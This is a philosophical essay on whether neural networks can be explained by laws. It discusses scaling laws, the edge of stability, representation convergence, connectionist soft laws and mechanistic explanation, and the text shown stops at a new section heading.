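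Prasetya applies these measures to the mammogram classifier. The instructions are strict, because only numbers that encode pixels may go into the first layer. But the conclusions concern only the density of breast tissue, and the pattern has an enormous number of premises, because he counts the information about all the weights as premises. He concludes that neither this classifier nor AI systems in general can be explained on Kitcher's account.

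Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a derivation that unifies less is still an explanation. Kitcher's derivations are deductive arguments, and one that falls outside the best set of patterns may belong to another set that also unifies our beliefs, though less well. But a set containing the argument about hexed salt also unifies our beliefs to some extent. If any degree of unification is enough, Kitcher's account no longer excludes the arguments that led philosophers to seek alternatives to Hempel's.

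Their better reply is that Kitcher's measures apply to theories, not single explanations, and that AI research does contain unifying patterns. Engineers use the classifier's architecture for many image tasks, including one with more than 1,000 categories, and its training method for many kinds of network. Interpretation methods, such as approximating a network with a decision tree, also work for many networks.

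The repaired deduction strengthens this reply. Prasetya counts each weight as part of a premise pattern, but Newton's pattern does not grow when an astronomer adds another moon, because the new mass and position only replace more letters. Weights can likewise replace letters in L, so that a few patterns, one for each kind of layer, cover every network that has such layers. Prasetya warns against reducing the number of premises by joining them into one long sentence, but replacing letters with weights does not do this.

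However, these patterns unify only arithmetic. We can use them to derive that an image produced a high value at one of the output units, but we can derive the output of an untrained network with random weights in the same way. The patterns do not connect the network's success to any feature of breast tissue. To explain that success through unification, we would need general statements, true of many networks with different weights, about what networks learn from such images.

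## Laws that hold across many networks

Some quantities obey the same equation in many networks with different weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such equations are the start of a physics of training, which it calls learning mechanics by analogy with classical and statistical mechanics. The theory would cover the course of training, the resulting weights and representations, and the network's performance. For a positivist, this is the most promising proposal so far, because its laws are about networks and not merely about processors that follow their programs.

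Simon and colleagues argue that networks are open to inspection. Engineers choose the architecture, the data, the quantity that training minimises and the rule for adjusting the weights, and they can record every weight at every step. Physicists usually have to infer a system's equations of motion from observation, but anyone can read a network's equations in its training program. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of explaining networks to complexity, since billions of weights affect one another nonlinearly and nobody has a simple description of data such as text. A gas poses a similar problem, which physicists solved by finding laws for pressure and temperature instead of following each molecule.

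### Five lines of evidence

Theorists can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly. One example is the deep linear network, whose units only multiply and add, without a function such as ReLU. The smallest one has two weights in a chain and turns an input x into w2·w1·x. Suppose the correct output is s·x and both weights start at the same small value w. With very small steps, each weight grows at a rate proportional to w(s − w²). This is close to s·w at first, so the early growth is exponential, and the network learns a relation of strength s = 4 about four times as fast as one of strength 1. Larger linear networks also learn the strongest relations between inputs and outputs first, and nonlinear networks often learn simple functions before complex ones.

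Further evidence comes from studying networks with infinitely many units in each layer, much as physicists derive the gas law for infinitely many particles. Training in these networks takes one of two forms, depending on how strongly theorists scale down the network's output. Either the weights hardly move, or the units adapt to features of the data. Networks of ordinary size show both forms.

Theorists have also learned to separate the effects of settings that engineers choose before training, such as the step size and the network's width. The best step size normally changes with width, but under a scaling rule from work on infinitely wide networks, it stays nearly constant. Engineers can therefore find it on a small network and use it on a large one.

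The remaining evidence consists of simple empirical laws and behaviour that recurs across different systems. For example, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical images when they start from the same random noise.

Sceptics object that researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that the large networks worth explaining are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that other sciences also took decades. They tell those who think language models are too complicated that a theory of one component can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole. Some critics want a theory of data instead, and Simon and colleagues agree that one is necessary, alongside a theory of how networks learn from the data. They also doubt that AI systems will complete the theory without human scientists. These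 replies give good reasons to keep trying, but they can't show that a general theory will arrive, and the laws already found are better evidence that one will.

### Scaling laws

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. At each position in a text, the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 0.1 would have a loss of 2.30.

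Scaling laws relate this loss to the size of the model and the amount of training. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) traces the study of these laws back to 1993 and credits Jared Kaplan and colleagues with the name. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), reported that loss falls as a power law in the number of weights, the amount of data and the compute (the total arithmetic in training). Under a power law, every tenfold increase in one of these cuts the avoidable part of the loss by the same percentage.

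Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can foresee every next word. A/N^α is the extra loss of a model that has only N weights, even if its training is perfect. B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text.

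Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With their values for the five constants, the formula predicts a loss of 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.921 (the three terms are rounded). Chinchilla has over four times as many weights as any model used to fit the formula, so this is a prediction about an unobserved case.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce those constants. They did not have the original data, so they recovered the results of 245 training runs from a published figure, reading each loss from the colour of a dot. They excluded five runs with unusually high losses and fitted the formula to the other 240.

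| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.921 | 1.974 |

The two predictions are close, but the original fit attributes 0.142 of Chinchilla's loss to the shortage of data, and the new one only 0.075. The original constants therefore imply that an engineer should use about 70 training tokens per weight, and the new ones about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues used the lower ratio for Chinchilla and also reached it by two other methods.

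Besiroglu and colleagues also noticed that the original margins of error were far too narrow, and calculated that margins like these would require about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that this happened because their fitting program averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped too early. The printed paper also rounded β to 0.28, enough to change the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Both mistakes concerned the constants. With the constants corrected, a law of the same form fitted badly only for the five excluded runs, in which the models had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per weight.

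An earlier disagreement had a similar explanation. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's group recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to how Kaplan's group had lowered the step size during training. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) tested this on very small models and found a different cause. When counting a model's weights, Kaplan's group had left out those that turn tokens into numbers, which are a large share of the total in the small models it studied.

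### Where scaling laws break down

Even a correct fit may not give a precise forecast. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for constants that fit four sets of training runs, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the estimates of how much compute a given loss would require differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this spread arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit, but on artificial data, even two fits within 1% of the best possible one gave estimates that differed by a factor of 74.6.

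Extended versions of the law have failed more directly. In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025), researchers trained small models, enlarged them by stacking copies of their layers, and continued training. Their formula implied that models with less initial training would eventually overtake the others. The researchers trained far enough to look for this, using up to about 2,000 tokens per weight in one case, but did not see it. They expect their formula to fail at very large numbers of tokens.

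Loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Average loss over all tokens follows a smooth curve, but according to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), performance on a particular task follows no predictable scaling law in most cases. It may rise suddenly, fall and rise again, or show no trend, and a law that holds in one experimental setup may fail in another. The evidence comes from models that other researchers had already trained, and better measurement may yet reveal more predictable patterns.

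### Why nobody has settled the exponents

A theory of scaling would derive α and β instead of fitting them. Simon and colleagues concede that no theory can yet do this reliably in realistic settings. The most complete attempt is *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), which calculates the data exponent from two properties of text.

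The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−c. A correlation estimated from P tokens has random noise of about 1/√P. A model can use only correlations larger than this noise, so the longest usable distance grows as P^(1/(2c)). When a model predicts a token from the previous n tokens, part of its loss is uncertainty that a longer context could remove, and this part shrinks as n^−g. If we set n to the longest usable distance, this avoidable loss falls as P^(−g/(2c)).

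For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, the measured values are g = 0.325 and c = 0.88, which give an exponent of 0.185. The exponent for a collection of Wikipedia articles is 0.141. Small models trained from scratch agreed with both exponents within the margin of error, although nobody had adjusted the theory to fit their loss curves. The theory does derive the exponents, but it assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach, which is not true of every architecture. The tests also cover only distances of a few tens of tokens, while current models accept contexts of more than 100,000 tokens.

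Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that the exponents do not depend on such details of the data. They argue that loss falls as the inverse of a network's width and of its depth. The number of weights, N, is roughly proportional to the width squared times the depth, so if width and depth grow together, loss falls as N^(−1/3). A different mechanism, in the function that turns scores into probabilities, gives an exponent of 1/3 for training time and hence for data. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, with standard errors of 0.02, which are compatible with these predictions.

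The two theories conflict, because 0.185 and 0.141 are far from 1/3. Liu and Gore could reply that their formula applies only to large, well-trained models, and they say their hypothesis needs more testing. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) offers some support for both theories. Its experiments produced power laws from data that contain none, as Liu and Gore would expect, but the exponents shifted steadily as the researchers simplified the language, which their theory would not lead us to expect. The pattern is therefore well supported, but its explanation is still in dispute.

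### The edge of stability

The edge of stability concerns the course of training, and a single weight x with the loss ½ax² illustrates where it comes from. Here a is the curvature, or how steeply the loss bends upwards on both sides of its minimum at x = 0. The slope at x is ax. Gradient descent subtracts the slope times the step size η, so the new weight is x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x. Repeated steps shrink x towards the minimum only if the factor 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, which for a positive curvature means that a must be less than 2/η.

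With η = 0.1, the threshold is 20. If a = 15, the factor is −0.5, and a weight that starts at 1 moves to −0.5, then 0.25, then −0.125. If a = 20, the weight jumps between 1 and −1 forever. If a = 25, the factor is −1.5, and the weight moves to −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.375, so every step increases the loss.

A network's loss curves by different amounts as its weights move in different directions. The sharpness is the largest of these curvatures, which is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. If the loss were quadratic, training with learning rate η would diverge whenever the sharpness exceeded 2/η.

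*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports experiments on networks of several architectures. The researchers trained them on small photographs, using all the training examples at every step. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, which is 200 for a step size of 0.01, and then hovered at or slightly above that value. The loss began to oscillate but continued to fall in the long run. When the researchers lowered the step size mid-run, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new, higher threshold.

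Training stays stable because the loss of a real network is not quadratic. We can see how in a small example where the curvature is itself a weight, s, so that the loss is ½sx². The slope with respect to s is ½x², so every step lowers s unless x is zero, and larger swings in x lower it more. With η = 0.1, s = 25 and x = 1, the swings grow to about 9.2 in seven steps. By then s has dropped to 16.7, below the threshold of 2/η = 20, and the swings die down. Simon and colleagues credit Damian and colleagues with a general version of this account, whose predictions closely match experiments. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function and proved that training on it ends with a sharpness just below 2/η.

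Theorists understand less well why the sharpness rises. They can prove that it does in deep linear networks, but they have no quantitative explanation for realistic networks.

### Whether different networks converge on the same representations

Networks with different weights may represent the world in similar ways. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that the better a language model performs, the more its representations resemble those of networks trained on images. Some researchers infer that all large networks are approaching a common model of reality, an idea called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

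Performing the same task does not guarantee that networks agree on which inputs are most alike. We can test this with the two small exclusive-or networks by listing, for each input, the other inputs whose hidden activations are nearest to its own. In the network with h1 and h2, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have identical activations, so each is the other's nearest neighbour. In the network with a and b, the nearest neighbours of both are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The two networks share no nearest neighbour for any of the four inputs, although they give the same outputs. If large networks do agree, their agreement is a fact about their training and data that needs an explanation.

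How far networks agree depends on the measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual similarity scores tend to rise with a network's width or depth, even when the networks agree no more closely. They corrected for this by using randomly shuffled data to calculate the score each pair of networks would get by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks trained on images and on text still agreed significantly about which items are near neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours are. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), agreement similarly fell to about 5% when the researchers required the networks' distances or similarities to match closely. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that large networks tend to group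 similar items together, which is much weaker than the claim that they share a model of reality.

### Whether these regularities are laws

These regularities must support predictions about unobserved cases to count as law-like, but they may have a limited range. Under Hooke's law, a spring's extension is proportional to the force on it. The law fails when a spring stretches too far, and the constant differs from spring to spring.

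The edge of stability meets this standard best. The calculation for a quadratic is pure mathematics, but the claim that the sharpness of real networks climbs to 2/η, where η is the step size, and stays there is empirical. It holds for different architectures, and we can use it to predict the effect of a different step size, which researchers confirmed by changing the step size during training. Its exact form applies to gradient descent that uses all the data at every step. Large models usually train on small random batches with more elaborate update rules, and theorists have not fully extended the account to these methods.

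Scaling laws are law-like in the way Hooke's law is. The same form holds for many kinds of model, but engineers have to measure the constants for each. The law also supports counterfactuals, because researchers can set N and D themselves and observe the result. Hoffmann and colleagues used their fits to predict that a model a quarter the size of Gopher, which has 280 billion weights, would outperform it if trained with the same compute on four times as much data. They then trained such a model, Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests. However, the fits that Mlodozeniec and Frei compare show that the law's predictions become very imprecise far from the data used to fit it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

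Convergence of representations is not yet a law. The claim that large networks are similar is indefinite until someone chooses a measure of similarity, and different measures give different answers. The agreement about neighbours could become a law if researchers could predict how much two networks will agree before anyone compares them.

### What the laws explain

These laws give the positivist some real deductive explanations. For example, they explain why Chinchilla should have a lower loss than Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, Gopher's predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132 = 2.000, after rounding, compared with 1.974 for Chinchilla. Gopher's larger size lowers its predicted loss by 0.031 relative to Chinchilla's, but its smaller amount of training data raises it by 0.057. This deduction uses one general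 law and four particular numbers, whereas a deduction from the weights would use billions. It also shows how a different size or amount of data would have changed the loss. Likewise, the edge of stability explains why the sharpness stops rising at 200 in one run and at 400 in another with half the step size.

Scaling laws do not explain why a model gave a particular answer. The number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D) are the same whatever the user asks, so they cannot explain why the model answered "Queens" to one question and "Paris" to another. They are also the same for two training runs that differ only in their random seed, even if the resulting models disagree. The laws predict average loss, and models with the same average can differ on individual tokens. Suppose a test contains only two tokens, and one model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 while another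 gives both 0.1. Both models have a loss of 2.30, but the first is much more likely to get the first token right.

A positivist could instead try to deduce the single answer from the starting weights, the training examples and the update rule, which together imply the final weights and therefore the answer. But this deduction doesn't use the aggregate laws, and it is much longer than the one that starts from the final weights.

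Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be a theory that gives up detail for insight. They compare it to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its abilities and personality to psychology. They expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They note that engineers train networks to tell dogs from cats because nobody can write down a formula that does it from pixels.

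## The argument that meanings in a distributed network obey no exact laws

People who ask why a model answered "Queens" usually want an explanation in terms of meanings, such as that the model recognised Feynman's name and retrieved his birthplace. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s that such statements cannot be exact laws in a distributed network, even if every unit follows its equation perfectly.

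### Exact laws for units, approximate laws for concepts

The best-known version of this argument is in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1988). His hypothesis concerns human intuition, meaning the skilled processing behind fluent speech or an expert's grasp of a physics problem. He proposes that an equation containing the weights governs the activations of this system's units, and that the concepts people consciously use have distributed representations. He concludes that a complete, formal and precise description of the system is generally tractable only in terms of its units, and that a description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, qualitative or approximate.

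His reason is that the model's definition specifies how units interact but not how patterns interact. An analyst has to work that out from the equations for the units, and can typically do so only approximately.

In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to form the past tense of English verbs. It can be described at two levels. At the level of concepts, it turns "go" into "went". At the lower level, its units code details of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the network learned 460 verbs, most of them regular, and did fairly well on new ones, so the rule "add -ed" describes much of what it did. But during training it also produced "broked" for "break", and critics found that it handled some new regular verbs badly. On Smolensky's view, we need the sound features and the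 weights to explain both the rule's success and its failures.

Smolensky compares explaining a network's concepts by its units to explaining the laws of thermodynamics by the mechanics of molecules. He also likens descriptions in terms of concepts to classical mechanics, which is approximately correct, and descriptions of units to quantum mechanics. A positivist can welcome both comparisons, since in each case physicists derive the approximate laws from more exact ones. Smolensky adds that a theory of the units must show where the approximation is valid and why.

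That may be harder for a network than for a gas. The pressure of a gas averages the effects of very many molecules, so a few unusual ones make no difference. A network does not always average out small differences. In the Feynman experiment, a difference in rounding changed a word and all the text after it.

Smolensky did not claim to prove his hypothesis, and he thought a substantial test was at least a decade away. His use of the word "tractable" also leaves open the possibility that exact laws about concepts exist but are too complicated to use.

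### Soft laws

The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson argue that cognitive processes follow soft laws, which are generalisations that hold only ceteris paribus, or other things being equal. They made this claim in several papers, including "Representations without Rules" (1989), and later in the book *Connectionism and the Philosophy of Psychology* (1996). In the book, they also accept that thinking requires a language of thought, a system of mental representations with a sentence-like structure. Their view is weaker than the claim that stored beliefs have no separate causal role, because under soft laws a belief can still have regular effects, even if they sometimes fail to occur.

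All psychological generalisations have exceptions. Aizawa, a critic of Horgan and Tienson, gives an example in *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument* (1994). A person who wants a beer, and believes she can get one from the refrigerator, will go to the refrigerator. She won't get there if she has a stroke or a jumbo jet falls on her. These exceptions come from outside psychology, and a law that has no others is called quasi-exceptionless. But she may also stay where she is because she is enjoying the conversation or thinks someone has wired a bomb to the refrigerator. Cognitive scientists traditionally expected to write such psychological conditions into the law until only the exceptions from outside psychology remained.

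Horgan and Tienson think that nobody could list all the factors relevant to most human decisions, even in principle. In their example, a basketball player has to decide whether to pass or shoot. The decision may depend on the speed and position of every other player, how well each is playing, where the referees are, how much time remains, and so on.

A distributed network suggests how a deterministic system could have only soft laws at the level of meaning. The argument has three premises:

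1. The arithmetic fixes what follows from each activation state.
2. Many activation states carry the same meaning.
3. Some states with the same meaning lead to states with different meanings.

Therefore, a law that mentions only meanings has exceptions.

Suppose a network has two hidden units whose average value, the readout, is usually high when a picture contains a dog. An observer says that the network represents a dog whenever the readout is above 0.5. The states (0.6, 0.5) and (1.0, 0.9) have readouts of 0.55 and 0.95, so both count as "dog". A unit in the next layer computes ReLU(readout − 0.8), and the network prints "dog" if the result is above zero. The result is 0 for the first state, so the network prints nothing, and 0.15 for the second, so it prints "dog". The generalisation "if the network represents a dog, it prints 'dog'" therefore has an exception, although no unit has malfunctioned.

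### Whether a better description removes the exceptions

The first premise is true of any deterministic network if the description of its state is complete. Whether the second is true depends on who assigns the meanings. In the example, the observer chose the threshold of 0.5, and with a threshold of 0.8 the generalisation would be exact. Litch (1996), in *Traditionalism and parallel distributed processing as qualitatively distinct models of the mind*, complains that Smolensky never describes how a network's states come to represent anything. She proposes that a state gets its content when learning gives it a place in the causal chain between perception and behaviour. On this basis, one could argue that a state too weak to make the network print "dog" does not mean "dog".

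A state may have several effects with different thresholds. Suppose a network prints "dog" when a readout is above 0.8, and another unit stops it from printing "cat" when the same readout is above 0.6. If "dog" means a readout above 0.8, a state with a readout of 0.7 blocks "cat" without representing a dog. If "dog" means a readout above 0.6, that state represents a dog, but the network doesn't print "dog". So no threshold makes it exactly true both that dog states cause the network to print "dog" and that only dog states block "cat".

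We can avoid thresholds by treating meaning as a matter of degree. If the readout r is the degree to which the network represents a dog, then the network prints "dog" when r is above 0.8 and blocks "cat" when r is above 0.6, and both laws are exact. Aizawa suggests a similar repair, in which activations stand for degrees of confidence that a dog is present, though Horgan told him that he did not want to rely on continuous representations.

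Even this repair fails if later units weight the activations differently from the readout. Suppose the network prints "dog" when 0.9·u1 + 0.1·u2 is above 0.8. The states (1.0, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.0) both have a readout r of 0.55, but their weighted sums are 0.91 and 0.19, so only the first prints the word. The readout leaves out the difference between the units, d = u1 − u2. The weighted sum equals r + 0.4·d, so a law that uses both r and d is exact. That law is still about meanings if d represents something, such as how close the animal is, but if d represents nothing, there is no exact law about meanings alone.

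The third premise is therefore true only if later processing depends on something that the assigned meanings leave out. Researchers have to study each network to find out whether it does, because distributed representation alone does not settle the question. Two meaningful quantities are enough for two units, but a layer of a large language model has thousands, and researchers would have to interpret every combination of activations that affects later layers. The argument therefore gives a good reason to expect exceptions in practice, but it does not rule out a better set of meanings that would remove them.

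Horgan and Tienson also argue from differences in training. In a passage that Aizawa quotes, they imagine a network that normally goes into state C when it receives input A, and into an incompatible state D when it receives B. Two networks with different initial weights may both learn this, yet one may go into C and the other into D when they receive A and B together. The generalisations about A and B therefore do not determine what happens when both inputs arrive. This is a good argument against laws that cover all such networks, and the two exclusive-or networks likewise give different outputs for (0.5, 0.5). But it does not apply to a single network, and Aizawa replies that there is a fact about what each network will do.

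### Exact rules that explain nothing

Aizawa goes further and argues that every such network has quasi-exceptionless rules about meanings. The equations for the units determine which pattern follows from which, and another set of rules assigns a meaning to each pattern. Together they imply rules for how one meaning leads to another.

Aizawa's example is a network with two input units and two output units, each either 0 or 1. The input 00 produces the output 00, which means "do not start fleeing", and the other three inputs produce 11, which means "start fleeing". Suppose the inputs 00 and 01 both mean "no dog is present", while 10 and 11 mean "a dog is present". When no dog is present, the network then starts fleeing if the input is 01 but not if it is 00. Aizawa combines the two cases into the rule "if no dog is present, start fleeing or do not start fleeing". Only a breakdown from outside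 could violate this rule, so he counts it as quasi-exceptionless.

The rule has no exceptions because it allows both of the things the network can do. A positivist cannot use it to explain why the network fled, since "it fled" does not follow from "it fled or it did not". A rule that excluded a third outcome would be more informative, but it still would not imply which of the remaining outcomes occurred. Aizawa thus shows that exact statements about meanings exist, but not that they explain what Horgan and Tienson thought no exact law could explain.

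We could make the rule more informative by adding probabilities. If 90 of 100 dog pictures produce readouts above 0.8, the network in the first example prints "dog" for 90% of them. But with the same weights, a collection with more fog or more distant dogs might give 60%. A statistical law about meanings therefore has to specify the kind of input it covers.

Horgan and Tienson reply that rules must also be tractable, meaning general and systematic enough to form a computer program. They think a list of inputs and outputs fails this test. Aizawa answers that programmers do write such lists as programs, and that the usual theory of tractability doesn't help because it measures how quickly the amount of computation grows as inputs get larger, whereas a typical network has a fixed number of input units.

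This answer works for four inputs but not for large networks. With 100 binary input units, there are about 10^30 possible inputs, and a computer reading a billion entries per second would need about 40 trillion years to go through the list. Aizawa reports a similar worry from the philosopher John Heil, who doubted that a finite task is tractable in any useful sense if it would outlast the universe. A complete list is also not law-like, for the same reason that the table of coin tosses is not.

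Horgan returned to tractability in *Modelling the noncomputational mind* (1997), a reply to Litch. He argued that transitions between cognitive states may not be tractably computable even when the network's own transitions are. *A defence of connectionism against the "syntactic" argument* (2001) also rejects Aizawa's way of finding rules in a network, partly because of how cognitive modellers work. The dispute is therefore more about what a statement needs, besides truth, to count as a rule than about whether some exact statement is true of a network.

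### Hedged laws in other sciences

If hedged laws cannot explain, then most of biology, geology and economics cannot explain much either. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in "Special Sciences" (1974) that the laws of these sciences normally have exceptions. His reason was nearly the same as in the argument about networks, that many different physical states can realise one economic or psychological state, and some of them may not have the usual effect. But he did not conclude that there are no such laws. In a later paper, he gave the example that a meandering river erodes its outer bank, other things being equal. This generalisation explains the shape of many valleys, though it fails if the river freezes.

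Fodor's reply shows that a generalisation can have exceptions and still have explanatory value. It also makes soft laws seem less specific to minds or networks. Horgan and Tienson claimed that the laws of everyday psychology differ in kind from basic physical laws, partly because the latter are not hedged in the same way. *Horgan and Tienson on Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2000) argues that their case for this is unpersuasive.

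In *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, Earman and Roberts argue that the laws of fundamental physics have no hedges, so the exceptions found in other sciences are not a feature of all laws. They also find no acceptable account of what keeps a hedged law from being trivial. For example, "Dog states lead to the word 'dog' unless something interferes" would be trivial if the only sign of interference were that the word did not appear, because nothing the network did could count against it.

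Lange, in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, replies that a hedge can have a definite meaning without a complete list of exceptions. His example is the generalization that only aristocrats were commissioned officers in the eighteenth-century British navy, unless a man was an aristocrat's protégé, or there was fraud, or he distinguished himself as an especially gallant sailor, "or something like that". A reader who knows these exceptions can often tell whether a new case is similar enough to count as another.

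Both sides can accept that a hedge is empty if we can identify the exceptions only by the failure of the prediction. In a network, researchers can often identify them earlier, because they can read the activations before the later layers run. In the first example, the hedge in "Dog states lead to the word 'dog' unless the readout is 0.8 or less" is not empty, because we can measure a readout of 0.55, predict that the word will not appear, and then check. The hedge includes a number as well as a meaning, so the example does not refute Horgan and Tienson's claim about laws stated only in terms of meanings. But the hedged generalization explains both the usual cases and the exceptions, which is what Smolensky wanted from a theory of the units.

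### Generalisations that hold within a range

James Woodward, a leading defender of the interventionist view of causation, argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that a generalisation can explain without being universal or free of exceptions, as long as it stays true under some range of interventions on the things it mentions. Generalisations that hold under more interventions support better explanations, so there is no sharp line between laws and other useful generalisations.

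In the first example, raising the readout from 0.2 to 0.95 makes the network print "dog", and lowering it again stops this. The generalisation is therefore useful for many changes, although it fails for readouts above 0.5 and up to 0.8. It is also ambiguous, because "make the network represent a dog" describes several interventions with different effects. Raising the readout from 0.2 to 0.55, for example, makes the network represent a dog but print nothing. To say what representing a dog causes, we have to specify the activation state or show that the choice makes no difference.

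Researchers face the same choice in language models. They often look for a direction in activation space, a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across many units, that corresponds to a concept or behaviour. One method is to subtract the average activations for prompts without the behaviour from the average for prompts with it. They then steer the model by adding this direction to its activations as it processes new prompts. If adding the direction had the same effect whatever else the prompt contained, this would support something close to an exact law.

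Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested directions they derived from seven types of prompt. All seven types changed behaviour in the intended way on average, but the effect varied greatly between individual cases and was often the opposite of the intended one. Directions for the same behaviour also often differed between prompt types, so they found no single direction that could represent the behaviour in every setting.

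These results support generalisations about averages more than explanations of single answers. Adding a direction can make a behaviour more common overall even if it makes the behaviour less likely for many prompts. Hempel's statistical model requires the effect to be highly probable in the case being explained, and a soft law should at least hold in normal cases. Frequent reversals suggest that neither condition is met. But a poor method of finding directions could produce the same reversals, so they do not show that the concept has no reliable direction.

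Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better when the activations with and without the behaviour were further apart, and when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. Researchers can measure both before they steer the model. A generalisation restricted to such cases still has exceptions, but its hedge has content, because researchers can use these measurements to predict where it is likely to hold.

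## Explaining a network by its mechanisms

When a steering direction has the opposite of its usual effect, researchers can narrow their generalisation about the direction until it no longer covers such cases. They can also trace what the added activations did in later layers. Philosophers known as new mechanists think that scientists often explain things by this kind of tracing and don't need exact laws to do it.

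### Parts, activities and organisation

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver published the best-known statement of this view in 2000. On their account, a mechanism consists of entities (its parts) and activities (what the parts do to produce change), organised so that they regularly lead from certain starting conditions to an outcome. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen call explanation by mechanism "explaining why by explaining how". To explain how a heart pumps blood, for example, we describe its chambers and valves, say that the chambers contract and the valves open and close, and give the order in which this happens.

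Scientists usually have to discover the parts first. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* takes three methods for this from the work of Bechtel and his co-authors. Decomposition breaks the system's task into smaller tasks, and localisation links each one to the part of the system that performs it. Recomposition, which is optional, puts the pieces together in a model.

Some early mechanists still mentioned laws. Stuart Glennan's 1996 definition of a mechanism required the parts to interact "according to direct causal laws", whereas Machamer, Darden and Craver wrote of activities. A leaking valve explains why one patient's heart pumps too little, and would explain it even if no other heart had ever leaked that way. A positivist can answer that the leak matters only because fluids flow from high pressure to low, which is a law. Mechanists accept that physical laws underlie every mechanism,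 but they let an explanation stop at activities that the relevant science treats as unproblematic. In a network, these could be multiplication, addition and functions such as ReLU.

A system also contains parts that contribute nothing to the phenomenon. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test for excluding them. A part belongs to the mechanism if changing the part changes what the whole does and activating the whole changes what the part does.

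In the exclusive-or network, the hidden unit h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) passes this test. If we force it to 0, the output for (1, 1) becomes 2 instead of 0. If we change the input from (1, 0) to (1, 1), h2 rises from 0 to 1. The idle third unit, h3, fails. Forcing it to 1 would change the output, but it stays at 0 for all four inputs. Craver's test therefore gives a reason to leave out idle parts, and Hempel's schema has no rule for doing so.

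The test has a weakness, though. We can make this network perform its task only by changing its inputs, which also cause the hidden units' activity, so we never change the whole separately from its parts.

### Causes and interventions

"Changing a part" also needs a stricter meaning. Woodward sets four conditions on an intervention meant to show whether X causes Y, and Buijsman (2026) quotes them in full in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*. The intervention must cause the change in X. It must take control of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes. It must affect Y only through X. Finally, it must be statistically independent of any other cause of Y that does not act through X.

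We can see why this matters by working out how h1 affects the output of the small network. For the input (1, 0), h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and y is 1. If we overwrite h1 with 2 and leave h2 at 0, y rises to 2, so h1 raises the output. If we instead raise h1 to 2 by changing x2 to 1, y drops to 0, because changing x2 also raises h2, which lowers the output. From that result alone, we could wrongly conclude that h1 lowers the output.

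The truth of this causal claim depends only on what happens in this network when somebody sets h1, so the claim does not require a universal law. The equation y = h1 − 2·h2 is general enough for Woodward's account, so Páez's objection that a network's weights are facts about a single object does not undermine an interventionist explanation.

### The case for studying networks as biologists study organisms

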